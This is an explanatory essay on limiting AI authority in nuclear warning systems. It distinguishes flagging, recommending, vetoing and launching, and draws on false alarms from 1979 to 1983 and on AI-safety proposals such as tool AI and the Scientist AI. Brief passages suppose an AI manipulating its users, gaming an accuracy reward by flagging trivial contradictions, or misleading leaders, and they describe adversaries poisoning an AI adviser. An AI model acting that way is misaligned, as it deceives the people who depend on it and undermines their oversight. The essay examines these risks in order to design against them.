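# AI that flags contradictions but does not recommend, veto or launch: limiting machine authority in nuclear and other high-stakes military decisions

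## How a nuclear warning reaches a decision, and where AI enters

Nuclear early warning is the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack. States that maintain it run satellites, radars and staffed warning centres around the clock, connected to the person or small group with the authority to order a nuclear strike. In the worst cases, a leader must decide within a few minutes of the first sensor reading. Militaries are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the sensors and to the analysis around them. An AI system could be limited to pointing out that two pieces of evidence contradict each other, or it could also be able to recommend a response, hold up a human's order, or launch a weapon. Which of these powers it should have depends partly on where it sits in the warning process and how much time people have to check its work.

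Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes two American terms, nuclear command and control (NC2) and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, which includes managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the President exercises that authority. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI office, notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a great many networks outside NC3 feed into it or could do so. A government can therefore keep AI out of NC2 entirely and still have it in NC3 or in an intelligence system outside NC3.

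### From detection to order

American procedure is the best documented. Suppose Russia launches an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, puts the first detection at about one minute after launch, when an infrared satellite registers the rocket's hot plume. The engines burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite automatically and instantly transmits its data to several places, among them NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the US Space Force has retired the last two spacecraft of the Defense Support Program, which first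 flew in 1970, while it prepares to field a new warning architecture.

When the engines stop, the bright plume disappears, and ground radars have to pick up the missile as it climbs above their horizon. They measure its path, and computers project where it will land. The first American warning radars, which date from around 1960, gave fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Radar confirmation would therefore come about halfway through a thirty-minute flight. It can come sooner on other routes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of American launch procedures, told the NZ Herald that two radar sites in Alaska would detect a North Korean missile within a few minutes.

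Warning officers want both kinds of sensor to agree because they rely on different physics. An infrared satellite detects heat, and a radar detects radio waves reflected off a solid object. Sunlight on high clouds can look like a rocket plume to a satellite but returns no radar echo, and a radar fault can produce a track without a heat source. If, for illustration, each sensor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in some period, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of both giving one would be one in a million. This calculation fails if a single error can enter both streams of data. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have read it as a real attack, since a realistic tape imitates the data from every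 sensor.

People then have to assess the sensor data. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing American systems detect and track launches with semi-automated technology but still rely on human operators to interpret the result. NORAD and American space operators do much of this work, and they cannot wait for certainty. The Nautilus Institute (2026), a security research group, studied a redacted STRATCOM instruction on missile warning and found that, for regional theatre warning, the doctrine accepts possible false warnings to gain time to alert.

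The conference with commanders starts before the assessment is finished. In Blair's account of a North Korean launch, the head of STRATCOM, the President and the President's top advisers would already be on an emergency call while the Alaskan radars were still acquiring the missile. A leader may therefore hear of an attack when only one kind of sensor has reported it, and learn during the call whether another kind confirms it.

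The President is then briefed and must choose how to respond. The Japan Times (2017) reports Blair's estimate that, in a Russian attack with 100 ICBMs, the President would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire America's land-based missiles. No second person has to agree, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, stresses that nobody can cancel the order afterwards if the alarm proves false.

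A human has to activate the Emergency Action Message, the coded instruction to the forces, but its delivery to commanders in the field is then automatic, according to the political scientist Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Launch crews then carry out their steps by hand. In the retired Minuteman II system, the crew heard an alarm, received a coded message over loudspeakers, checked that it was genuine and unlocked a small red safe. The whole launch sequence took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

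These figures come from different decades and scenarios, so together they give only a rough timeline. Out of thirty minutes, detection takes one, the President's decision up to ten, and the launch up to five. That leaves about fourteen minutes for radar confirmation, assessment, finding the President, the conference and the briefing, with no margin for delay. Sensing at the start and message delivery at the end are largely automatic. The steps between them involve the most human judgment and account for most of the time that might be saved.

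### Shorter clocks, and the pressure to fire first

Some other nuclear-armed states would have much less than thirty minutes. Postol (2022), a physicist and long-standing critic of missile-defence and warning technology, calculates that Russian leaders would have seven to eight minutes of radar warning against missiles from American submarines, a quarter to a third of the time American leaders would have. He also holds that Russia's newest warning satellites can only look along the edge of the Earth, so they cannot keep a general watch for launches worldwide. If he is right, Moscow could have only radar evidence of an attack. Britain could have even less time. The Independent puts the flight of a ballistic missile from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad to London at about six minutes, and the first warning would come either from American infrared satellites or from the radar at Fylingdales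 in Yorkshire.

The importance of these minutes depends on how a state plans to use them. Launch on warning is a posture that allows a state to retaliate after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. The United States officially calls a closely related option "launch under attack". Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find and may not survive a first strike, so launching early lets a state use them before they are destroyed. The danger is that the leader acts on sensor data, before any explosion has proved that the attack is real. The option was barely practical with radars alone and became more robust in the early 1970s, when infrared satellites added warning from the moment of launch. American strategists disagreed about it from early on. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under Reagan, denounced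 it in the *Washington Post*, as the National Security Archive (2019) recounts. The Minuteman force stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended.

A leader who rejects launch on warning can take longer to decide. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so a state that trusts them to survive can wait out a false alarm, or even absorb a real first strike, and then decide how to respond. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after an attack a second-strike capability, and it underlies the idea of strategic stability. Horowitz describes a strategically stable situation as one in which, even in a crisis, states that wish to avoid war feel no pressure to strike pre-emptively. War can still happen, but only if a state wants it. In an unstable situation, a state might start a nuclear war it would rather avoid because it fears losing its weapons if it waits.

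AI can either reduce or increase the pressure to launch early. Better warning could spare leaders a false alarm, but Shanahan points to AI that locates submarines or mobile launchers, which would give a state that expected to lose its hidden forces more reason to use them early. Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be more likely than confident states to risk handing dangerous tasks to machines. He presents this as theory because the integration of AI into nuclear systems is too recent to provide the evidence needed to test it. The theory implies that the governments with the least time to check a machine's output may be the most tempted to rely on it.

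New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, that China's arsenal is growing and that France plans to enlarge its own.

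### AI in use, AI on order, and AI on paper

Parts of the nuclear infrastructure have run automatically since the 1960s on rules that programmers wrote in advance. Machine learning, which is newer to the field, derives its rules from examples, and those rules are usually too complex for a person to read. When officials speak of "AI" in warning, they mostly mean machine learning, and there is little public evidence that any state has it working inside the core warning chain. Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any specific nation used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control.

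The clearest deployed uses of AI are adjacent to that chain. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its 2026 operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear applications are a lower priority for now, although work continues on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warned more urgently that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because they draw the boundary of nuclear applications in different places. An intelligence summary that a language model helped to write is not part of any NC3 system, but it can still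 affect how an officer interprets a warning an hour later, and the officer may not know that a model was involved. For this reason, Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

Closer to the sensors, there is evidence that AI is being developed and procured. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to Agahi, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators can set aside the tracks that are not. The task is narrow and its answers can be checked, but a wrong answer could lead an operator to set aside a real missile.

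In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military, invited companies to propose a far broader system. It would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. The unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software must attribute events to particular actors or platforms, attach a confidence score to its alerts, and record where its data came from. Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as an answer to the confusion of missile defence, where crews with too few interceptors must decide quickly what to shoot at.

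The solicitation requests prototypes and does not mention nuclear warning. It is relevant because the infrared satellites and radars that detect missiles serve both regional defence and strategic warning. The difference between two seconds and five matters to an interceptor crew but is trivial for a president with ten minutes to decide. For the president, it matters more whether anyone has time to check the separate readings that went into the fused picture, and the required record of data sources would help with that. Yet the Defense Innovation Unit wants the same alerts to serve an analyst who works on each one, a human who supervises and can step in, and a fully automated workflow. It also wants a direct machine-to-machine channel into command-and-control software, and the design lets whoever connects the alerts decide how much authority they carry.

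Senior officers have similar hopes for Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme that President Trump announced in January 2025. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that military leaders see a key role for AI in the programme's command-and-control system, which is still taking shape. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. Shanahan, who quotes the testimony, wrote that September that he saw no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Cotton's testimony fits that view easily only if "decision-making" means the analysis that precedes a decision.

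Other uses are still proposals. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or search sensor readings for unusual patterns that suggest a broken instrument. Agahi sees value in both. Lin lists other possible uses, including drafting operational plans before a conflict, integrating sensor data across a region, and offering commanders possible courses of action. The time a human has to review the output varies greatly between these uses. A planner can spend weeks reviewing a cruise-missile route suggested by an algorithm, while an officer in a warning centre may have a minute or two to review a track combined from several sensors.

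Less is publicly known about the other nuclear-armed states. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. It involved no machine learning. China, France and Britain, like the United States, have publicly committed to human control over nuclear weapons. Those commitments concern the decision to use the weapons, and they reveal almost nothing about the software that China, France and Britain use to filter radar tracks or summarise intelligence.

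Even a sincere promise that a human will decide therefore leaves open what information that human will see. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has shortened the process so much that people need AI to keep up. If AI is used before the decision, how much authority should its output carry?

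## Flagging, recommending, vetoing and launching: what each means

A machine in a nuclear warning process can hold any of four kinds of authority. Flagging means reporting that two or more items conflict, without saying what to do about it. Recommending means naming or ranking courses of action. A veto is the power to stop or delay an action that a human has ordered. Launch authority is the power to order or start the use of a weapon.

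A flag-only tool is an AI system whose only permitted output is a notice that names items that contradict one another and gives the evidence. The items can be sensor readings, reports, assumptions or plans, and they contradict one another if they cannot all be true or are very unlikely to be true together. The term "flag-only tool" is new. It combines ideas from nuclear policy and from research on automation and AI safety, though most of the people who developed those ideas meant something broader.

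### One warning, four outputs

Suppose an infrared satellite registers five rocket plumes at 03:00. A ground radar should be able to see missiles on those courses by 03:15. At 03:17 the radar has no tracks, and its self-test has found no fault. The invented messages below show what a system with each kind of authority might show the duty officer.

| Authority | Output |
|---|---|
| Flag | "Satellite A registered five launches at 03:00. Missiles on those courses would be in view of Radar B by 03:15. Radar B passed its self-test at 03:16 and has no tracks at 03:17. These readings are very unlikely all to be correct." |
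| Recommendation | "Probable false alarm. Keep forces at their present alert level and wait for Radar C." |
| Veto | "Launch order received at 03:18. Transmission suspended while Satellite A and Radar B disagree." |
| Launch | "Attack assessed as real. Launch order sent to missile crews at 03:18." |

The flag leaves the officer to work out which instrument is wrong. The recommendation settles that question and adds a course of action. Its advice is cautious, but "Disperse the bombers" would also be a recommendation. The veto takes effect only after a human has given an order, and the launch message involves no human order.

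A government can grant or withhold each power separately. A mechanical interlock, for example, can veto an action by blocking it until some condition holds, but it never gives advice. Authority also differs from influence, because a flag could change a president's mind and an officer could ignore a recommendation. The definitions limit what a machine may display or set in motion, but they do not predict how strongly people will react.

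### The stages of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a standard engineering framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They argued that the choice matters because automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. Their model has four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting.

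In the 03:00 warning, the satellite and the radar acquire the information. Comparing their readings is analysis, and the flag reports the result. The recommendation is part of selecting a decision, and the launch order is an action. The veto involves both, because the machine selects a decision (do not proceed) and carries it out by holding back the message.

A flag-only tool must stay out of the last two stages, and within analysis it may only compare items and report a mismatch, leaving a person to weigh them. The limit within analysis is needed because software that merges every reading into the single judgement "attack under way" is also doing analysis, even though it names no course of action. The principle places no limit on the first stage, so satellites can still collect and transmit data automatically.

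### Why a human in the loop does not settle the matter

Governments usually discuss machine authority in terms of whether a human is in the loop or on the loop. A human in the loop must approve an action before the machine can complete it, while a human on the loop supervises a machine that goes ahead unless stopped. A rule that keeps a human in the loop for nuclear use forbids a machine to launch on its own authority, but it permits the machine to make recommendations and even to veto a launch.

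The phrase is also less settled than its frequent use suggests. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions but no shared definition of human control or of either kind of loop. States also have not specified which actions "critical to informing and executing" such a decision must stay in human hands. "Informing" alone could cover most of the analysis that reaches a leader. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that 30 specialists at a workshop also knew of no agreed account of what the public commitments to human control require in practice.

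A machine can shape a decision without any authority over the final step. For example, software might show a president three options, all of them strikes, and leave out waiting. If the president picks the smallest strike, a human has made the decision and is still in the loop, but the president may never notice that waiting was missing.

Leaders had a version of this problem before modern AI. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) cites Richard Garwin's complaint that the American warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop placed decision support and planning, which includes preparing menus of options, among the higher-risk uses of AI. They also wanted more psychological research on how people respond to different framings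 and patterns of options. Yet the resulting recommendations emphasise a human in the loop and give launch authority as the example of a component to put off limits. That limit is easier to set because states already largely agree on it. Limits on menus prepared by AI are harder to set, and the recommendations leave them to guidelines that nobody has written.

### Advisers, planners and an algorithm for restraint

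Several proposed or actual systems help show where flagging ends and recommending begins. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in 2017 with nuclear-security and AI specialists. They imagined AI as a "trusted adviser" that advises leaders on escalation but has no connection to the launchers. They thought this was a reasonable prospect by 2040, at least for some parts of the decision. They expected commanders to rate an AI's suggestions at least as highly as a human adviser's once it could play parts of military wargames better than people, and they warned that this trust might be unjustified. Some workshop participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could imagine growing comfortable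 with it.

RAND's adviser is a recommender, and keeping it away from the launchers removes only its authority to launch. Geist and Lohn allowed that an adviser of proven quality could reduce human error and so make war less likely. They also described how an enemy might hack it, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading inputs. An enemy might even believe it had found a pattern of launches that the AI would judge safe while missiles were already in flight.

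Eight years later, Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, judged that the RAND forecast had largely come true, because major powers increasingly use AI in nuclear command and control for information flows, situational awareness and cybersecurity. This evidence supports a weaker claim, since all three uses can stop at analysis, whereas the forecast was about advice on escalation. Calabria's main worry applies to both analysis and advice. He expects better AI to make leaders overconfident in a crisis, and he argues that the sophistication that reduces routine errors also makes an AI better at misleading people convincingly.

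DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran Deep Green, a non-nuclear project to help US Army commanders make decisions. The project put different kinds of authority into separate modules. Blitzkrieg showed the likely results of a human commander's plan but did no planning itself. Crystal Ball scored possible futures for flexibility, usefulness and likelihood, then picked the best choices and presented them to the commander. The interface could interpret a plan the commander had sketched and put it into action.

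In Deep Green, the Crystal Ball module made recommendations, while Blitzkrieg forecast results, which is still more than flagging. Blitzkrieg would have been a flag-only tool if it had reported only contradictions, such as a plan whose fourth step needed a bridge that its second step would destroy. In practice, forecasting may differ little from recommending. Although Blitzkrieg does not rank plans, a commander can use its forecasts to do so by running five plans through it and picking the one with the fewest predicted losses.

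Sankaran, a public-policy scholar, makes the proposal closest in spirit to flagging. He distinguishes two stresses on people in the nuclear chain of command. One is having too much information in too little time, which computers already help with. The other is the fear of causing deaths on an immense scale, perhaps by mistake. He wants an algorithm that addresses the second stress by testing from several perspectives, not only a technical one, whether an alert is genuine. Developers would train it on past false alerts and failures of warning systems. If an alert looked false, the algorithm could give reasons to believe that no launch was happening, even when everyone feared an attack. Its output could also reassure leaders that the course they were approving was justified.

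A flag-only tool could do part of that work. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of an American attack, later explaining that people do not start a war with only five missiles. A flag could have shown the same mismatch between the reported number and an assumption about what a first strike would look like. Petrov would still have had to decide which to doubt. Sankaran's algorithm would go further by assessing whether the alert was accurate and, if it found the alert false, presenting the case for that conclusion.

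Its training data could bias that judgement towards dismissing a warning as a false alarm. There have been many false alarms but, as Geist and Lohn point out, no nuclear exchange to learn from. An algorithm could learn what false alarms have in common without learning how a real attack would differ from them. Data from missile tests and space launches would teach it to recognise a rocket, but that is only part of recognising an attack.

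Sankaran's other historical example suggests that flags may not always favour restraint. During Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in 1983, the American general Leonard Perroots recommended against raising US readiness, even though parts of the Soviet armed forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. A presidential advisory board later called this fortuitous but ill-informed. A flag could have shown that the Soviet alert contradicted any assumption that Moscow regarded the exercise as routine. Perroots would then have known more, but he might also have been more inclined to favour raising readiness.

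### Tools, oracles and the Scientist AI

AI safety researchers have also looked for ways to use a capable machine without letting it act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the idea of "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as the model in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can use or ignore.

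In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. In a warning centre, such a tool would recommend actions, and somebody would have to choose in advance what it should maximise, such as the number of lives saved or the number of missiles that survive. A consistency check needs no such goal, so its designers do not have to decide what a country should want in a nuclear crisis. They must still decide how unlikely a combination of readings has to be before it triggers a flag.

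An "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky resisted comparing his "tool" to an oracle because he understood an oracle to be an agent trapped in a box, with goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, classed Karnofsky's tool as a kind of planning oracle in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). In the discussion below Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool than for an agent, even if "tool" sounds safer in English, though he did not deny some difference in safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a tool as a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour. He doubted that this would make a very powerful tool safe, because a strong enough search for solutions may behave much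 like the pursuit of a goal.

The most developed recent proposal is the "Scientist AI" of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly. Given a question and a context, the system estimates the probability that an answer or interpretation is true. Its developers would train it to understand and explain events, without giving it goals to pursue in the world.

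A Scientist AI could nevertheless end up vetoing, recommending and launching, none of which a flag-only tool may do. Bengio and colleagues want to use it as a guardrail that calculates the chance of harm from an AI agent's proposed action and decides whether to allow it. That guardrail would be a veto if it were applied to a human's order. They also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and then feeding it the results of each action. The first answer would already be a recommendation, and if the user connected the answers to a weapon, the system could gain launch authority too.

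A flag-only tool does less than any of these designs. It reports contradictions in existing records, so an officer can check a flag by looking at the readings it names. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, it does not calculate a best action. It also accepts no open questions, so nobody can ask it what to do, as they could ask an oracle. The Scientist AI could give a probability that an attack is under way and delay or block an action, but a flag-only tool can do neither.

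A flag-only tool may have information that would help an officer identify the faulty instrument, but it has to withhold it. Limiting the tool's output also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the tool can still influence users through what it flags. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, lists the possibility that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, will manipulate its users into asking easy, useless ones. A flag-only tool takes no questions, but if developers reward it for accuracy, it could learn to flag trivial contradictions, where it is always correct, and miss the difficult ones that matter.

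### Hard cases

Outputs that name no action but still push the reader towards one are harder to classify than launch orders, which few designers would confuse with flags.

A display that reads "Probability of attack: 67%" is not a recommendation, but it is not a flag either, because it does not name any items that disagree. It can also hide a disagreement by combining conflicting readings into one number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an attack before any sensor reading are 1 to 1,000. A satellite reading that is 20,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times raises the odds to 20 to 1. The radar shows no tracks, although an attack should produce some. This is ten times as likely if there is no attack, so the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%.

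Suppose instead that the satellite reading is weaker, only 2,000 times as likely during an attack as otherwise, and that any missiles would not yet be in the radar's view. The odds of an attack are again 2 to 1, or 67%. In the first case, two instruments conflict sharply, which the 67% doesn't show and an officer ought to investigate. In the second, the figure rests on one moderately strong reading that nothing contradicts, and the officer can expect radar evidence within minutes. The figure also depends heavily on the starting odds, which are partly a political judgement about the enemy. If they were 1 to 10,000, the first result would be 17%.

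An AI limited to flagging contradictions therefore may not report the probability of an attack. If procedure tells officers to respond when that probability exceeds some threshold, such as 60%, reporting it is also a recommendation. A flag may include the probability that the satellite and the radar are both correct, given their known fault rates, because this is evidence for the contradiction.

A ranked list of explanations is also outside the limit, even though it ranks no courses of action and so does not meet the definition of a recommendation. A list such as "1. Satellite fault. 2. Radar fault. 3. Attack by missiles the radar cannot detect" guides the officer towards disbelieving the satellite, and where procedure ties each explanation to a response, ranking the explanations effectively ranks the responses. Removing the numbers would help only a little, since the software would still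 choose which explanations to include. A checklist of known faults, written by people in advance and kept beside the screen, could remind the officer of them without the software selecting or ranking explanations.

The red banner is acceptable if every flag appears in the same red and red does not already stand for an attack or an alert level in that warning centre. The colour is then only formatting. If the software picks red for some flags and yellow for others, the colour also conveys a judgement about how worried the reader should be. That judgement is not part of a flag, so a banner of this kind is not acceptable. Experiments are needed to find out how much colour and wording change decisions.

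A system can break the rule even if each of its flags is acceptable. For example, software might look for contradictions only in evidence of an attack. It flags the satellite's five plumes because the radar has no tracks, but never compares the radar's clean self-test with a maintenance log showing that the receiver restarted twice in the past hour. Each flag is accurate, but officers would soon learn to read a flag as "stand down", so the selection amounts to a recommendation. A state with secure submarines might reasonably prefer a bias towards restraint, since it can wait. It should then adopt that bias openly as policy, where people can debate it, rather than build it into a supposedly neutral check.

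Silence is harder to judge because a flag-only tool will be silent most of the time. An officer who sees no flag may conclude that the evidence is consistent, but the tool may have lost a data feed or never compared the relevant items. A single error that entered several data streams could also make them agree. Silence is permissible, but a message such as "All sources agree" is not, because it adds support for whatever the sensors show. Officers still need to know that the tool is running and which feeds it is reading. A separate monitor can show that without assessing the warning.

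Procedure can also give the absence of a flag an authority that the software's designers never intended. If a launch order goes out automatically unless a flag appears within a minute, the absence of a flag is part of the launch mechanism. The overall system is then no longer flag-only, even though the tool's code has not changed.

The same reasoning applies to a rule that somebody must resolve every flag before an order can proceed. The software cannot block the order itself, but the order waits because of its output, so the rule fails because it creates a veto in effect. If resolving a flag takes four minutes, it uses up 40% of the ten minutes that an American president might have. A rule that an officer must read the flag aloud on the emergency call is acceptable if the order can go ahead at the same time. If the order has to wait for the reading, the delay is shorter, but the flag still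 acts as a veto.

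## What counts as a contradiction and how a machine can find one

A flag-only tool needs a test for whether two items conflict. Strict logical contradictions are rare in a warning centre, so the test usually has to estimate how unlikely a combination of items is. This requires data on what each instrument can detect, when it should detect it, and how often it fails.

### Five kinds of contradiction

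Contradictions in a warning process differ mainly in what the software has to compare, and therefore in the data it needs.

| Kind | Example | Data the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor against sensor | A satellite reports launches, but a radar that should see the missiles has no tracks | Each sensor's field of view and the expected flight times |
| Reading against equipment health | A radar reports tracks while failing its self-test | Self-tests, maintenance logs and test schedules |
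| Warning against political context | Sensors report five missiles, but planners expect any first strike to be massive | A written statement of what planners expect |
| New report against old data | A supposed missile follows the path of a known object in orbit | Catalogues, launch notices and earlier reports |
| Plan against assumption or rule | An officer escalates an alert after the responsible command has judged the data false | The plan and the rule, in a form software can read |

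Routine records can supply one side of a comparison, as a minor American incident shows. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes a radar that picked up a spent rocket body in October 1979, shortly before the body fell out of orbit, and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. NORAD already kept a catalogue of objects in orbit, so software could have compared the new track with the old entry. The result would have depended on the catalogue's accuracy. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that NORAD's computers were too limited to run the most accurate tracking calculations on most of the 4,000 or more objects.

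In March 1980, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar site that was not yet operational reported a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors quickly because they knew tests were under way, and in the second case the organisers had notified everyone 72 hours ahead. Software with access to the test schedule could have used it to recognise the errors too.

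Political context is harder to check because it means comparing a warning with someone's expectation, which may be wrong. A flag-only tool can make that comparison only if someone has written the expectation down. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch but still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and that the simulation reached the live display by a route nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, leaves out this uncertainty.

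In a memorandum attached to Odom's White House cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that warning screens had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars that should have tracked the missiles were working normally but had detected none, and the warning satellites were also working and had seen no launches. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the contradiction within 60 seconds because some sensor data reached them directly. They and NORAD judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

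Software could have found this mismatch using the data available in 1979 if it had read the sensors directly. A tool that read only NORAD's display would have found no contradiction, because the simulation shown there was, in the words of a Union of Concerned Scientists title, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Whether an AI combining all the sensor data would have mistaken the tape for a real attack, as Lin argues, depends on where the false data entered. In 1979 it entered after the sensors, so the direct feeds did not contain it.

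The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip in the equipment that packaged NORAD's warnings for other command posts. To show that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent these posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that SAC's display went on to show 2,020 missiles and the Pentagon's showed 200, and that soon afterwards a display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly hit their targets already.

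Hart and Goldwater found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Software at SAC could have checked the numbers against the sensor data, because the satellites and one of the radars sent their data directly to SAC as well as to NORAD. Software that read only NORAD's own screens could not have done this, because the false numbers never appeared there and NORAD had no means of seeing what it was sending to the other posts.

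The alarm continued after officers found the contradiction. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the night minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). By one official account, NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40. At 2:49, the Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless upgraded the discussion to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in more senior people, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. That conference normally follows a judgement by NORAD's commander that a threat is possible, so the upgrade conflicted with a stated rule. Hart and Goldwater explain it as the officer's way of ending the incident and informing everyone, but Podvig finds that explanation much too generous. A tool could have put the 2:40 assessment beside the 2:49 upgrade, but it might have changed little, because the officers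 recognised the main contradiction early on and the conference still ended only 32 minutes after the first false reading.

A machine would have had much less to compare in Stanislav Petrov's case. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported one launch from the American missile fields, then more, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, think the cause was probably sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana when the sun, clouds and satellite lined up. Petrov noticed that five missiles did not fit the massive strike he had been led to expect. The system's stated confidence did not help him, because he recalled that the satellites reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty" (quoted in Sankaran).

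Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, the more reliable technology, showed nothing unusual. But the radar would not have detected missiles until minutes later. Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, and Petrov is said to have reached his judgement in less than five minutes. At that point the radar would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so software that flagged the lack of radar detections as a contradiction would have been mistaken, even though the alarm was false.

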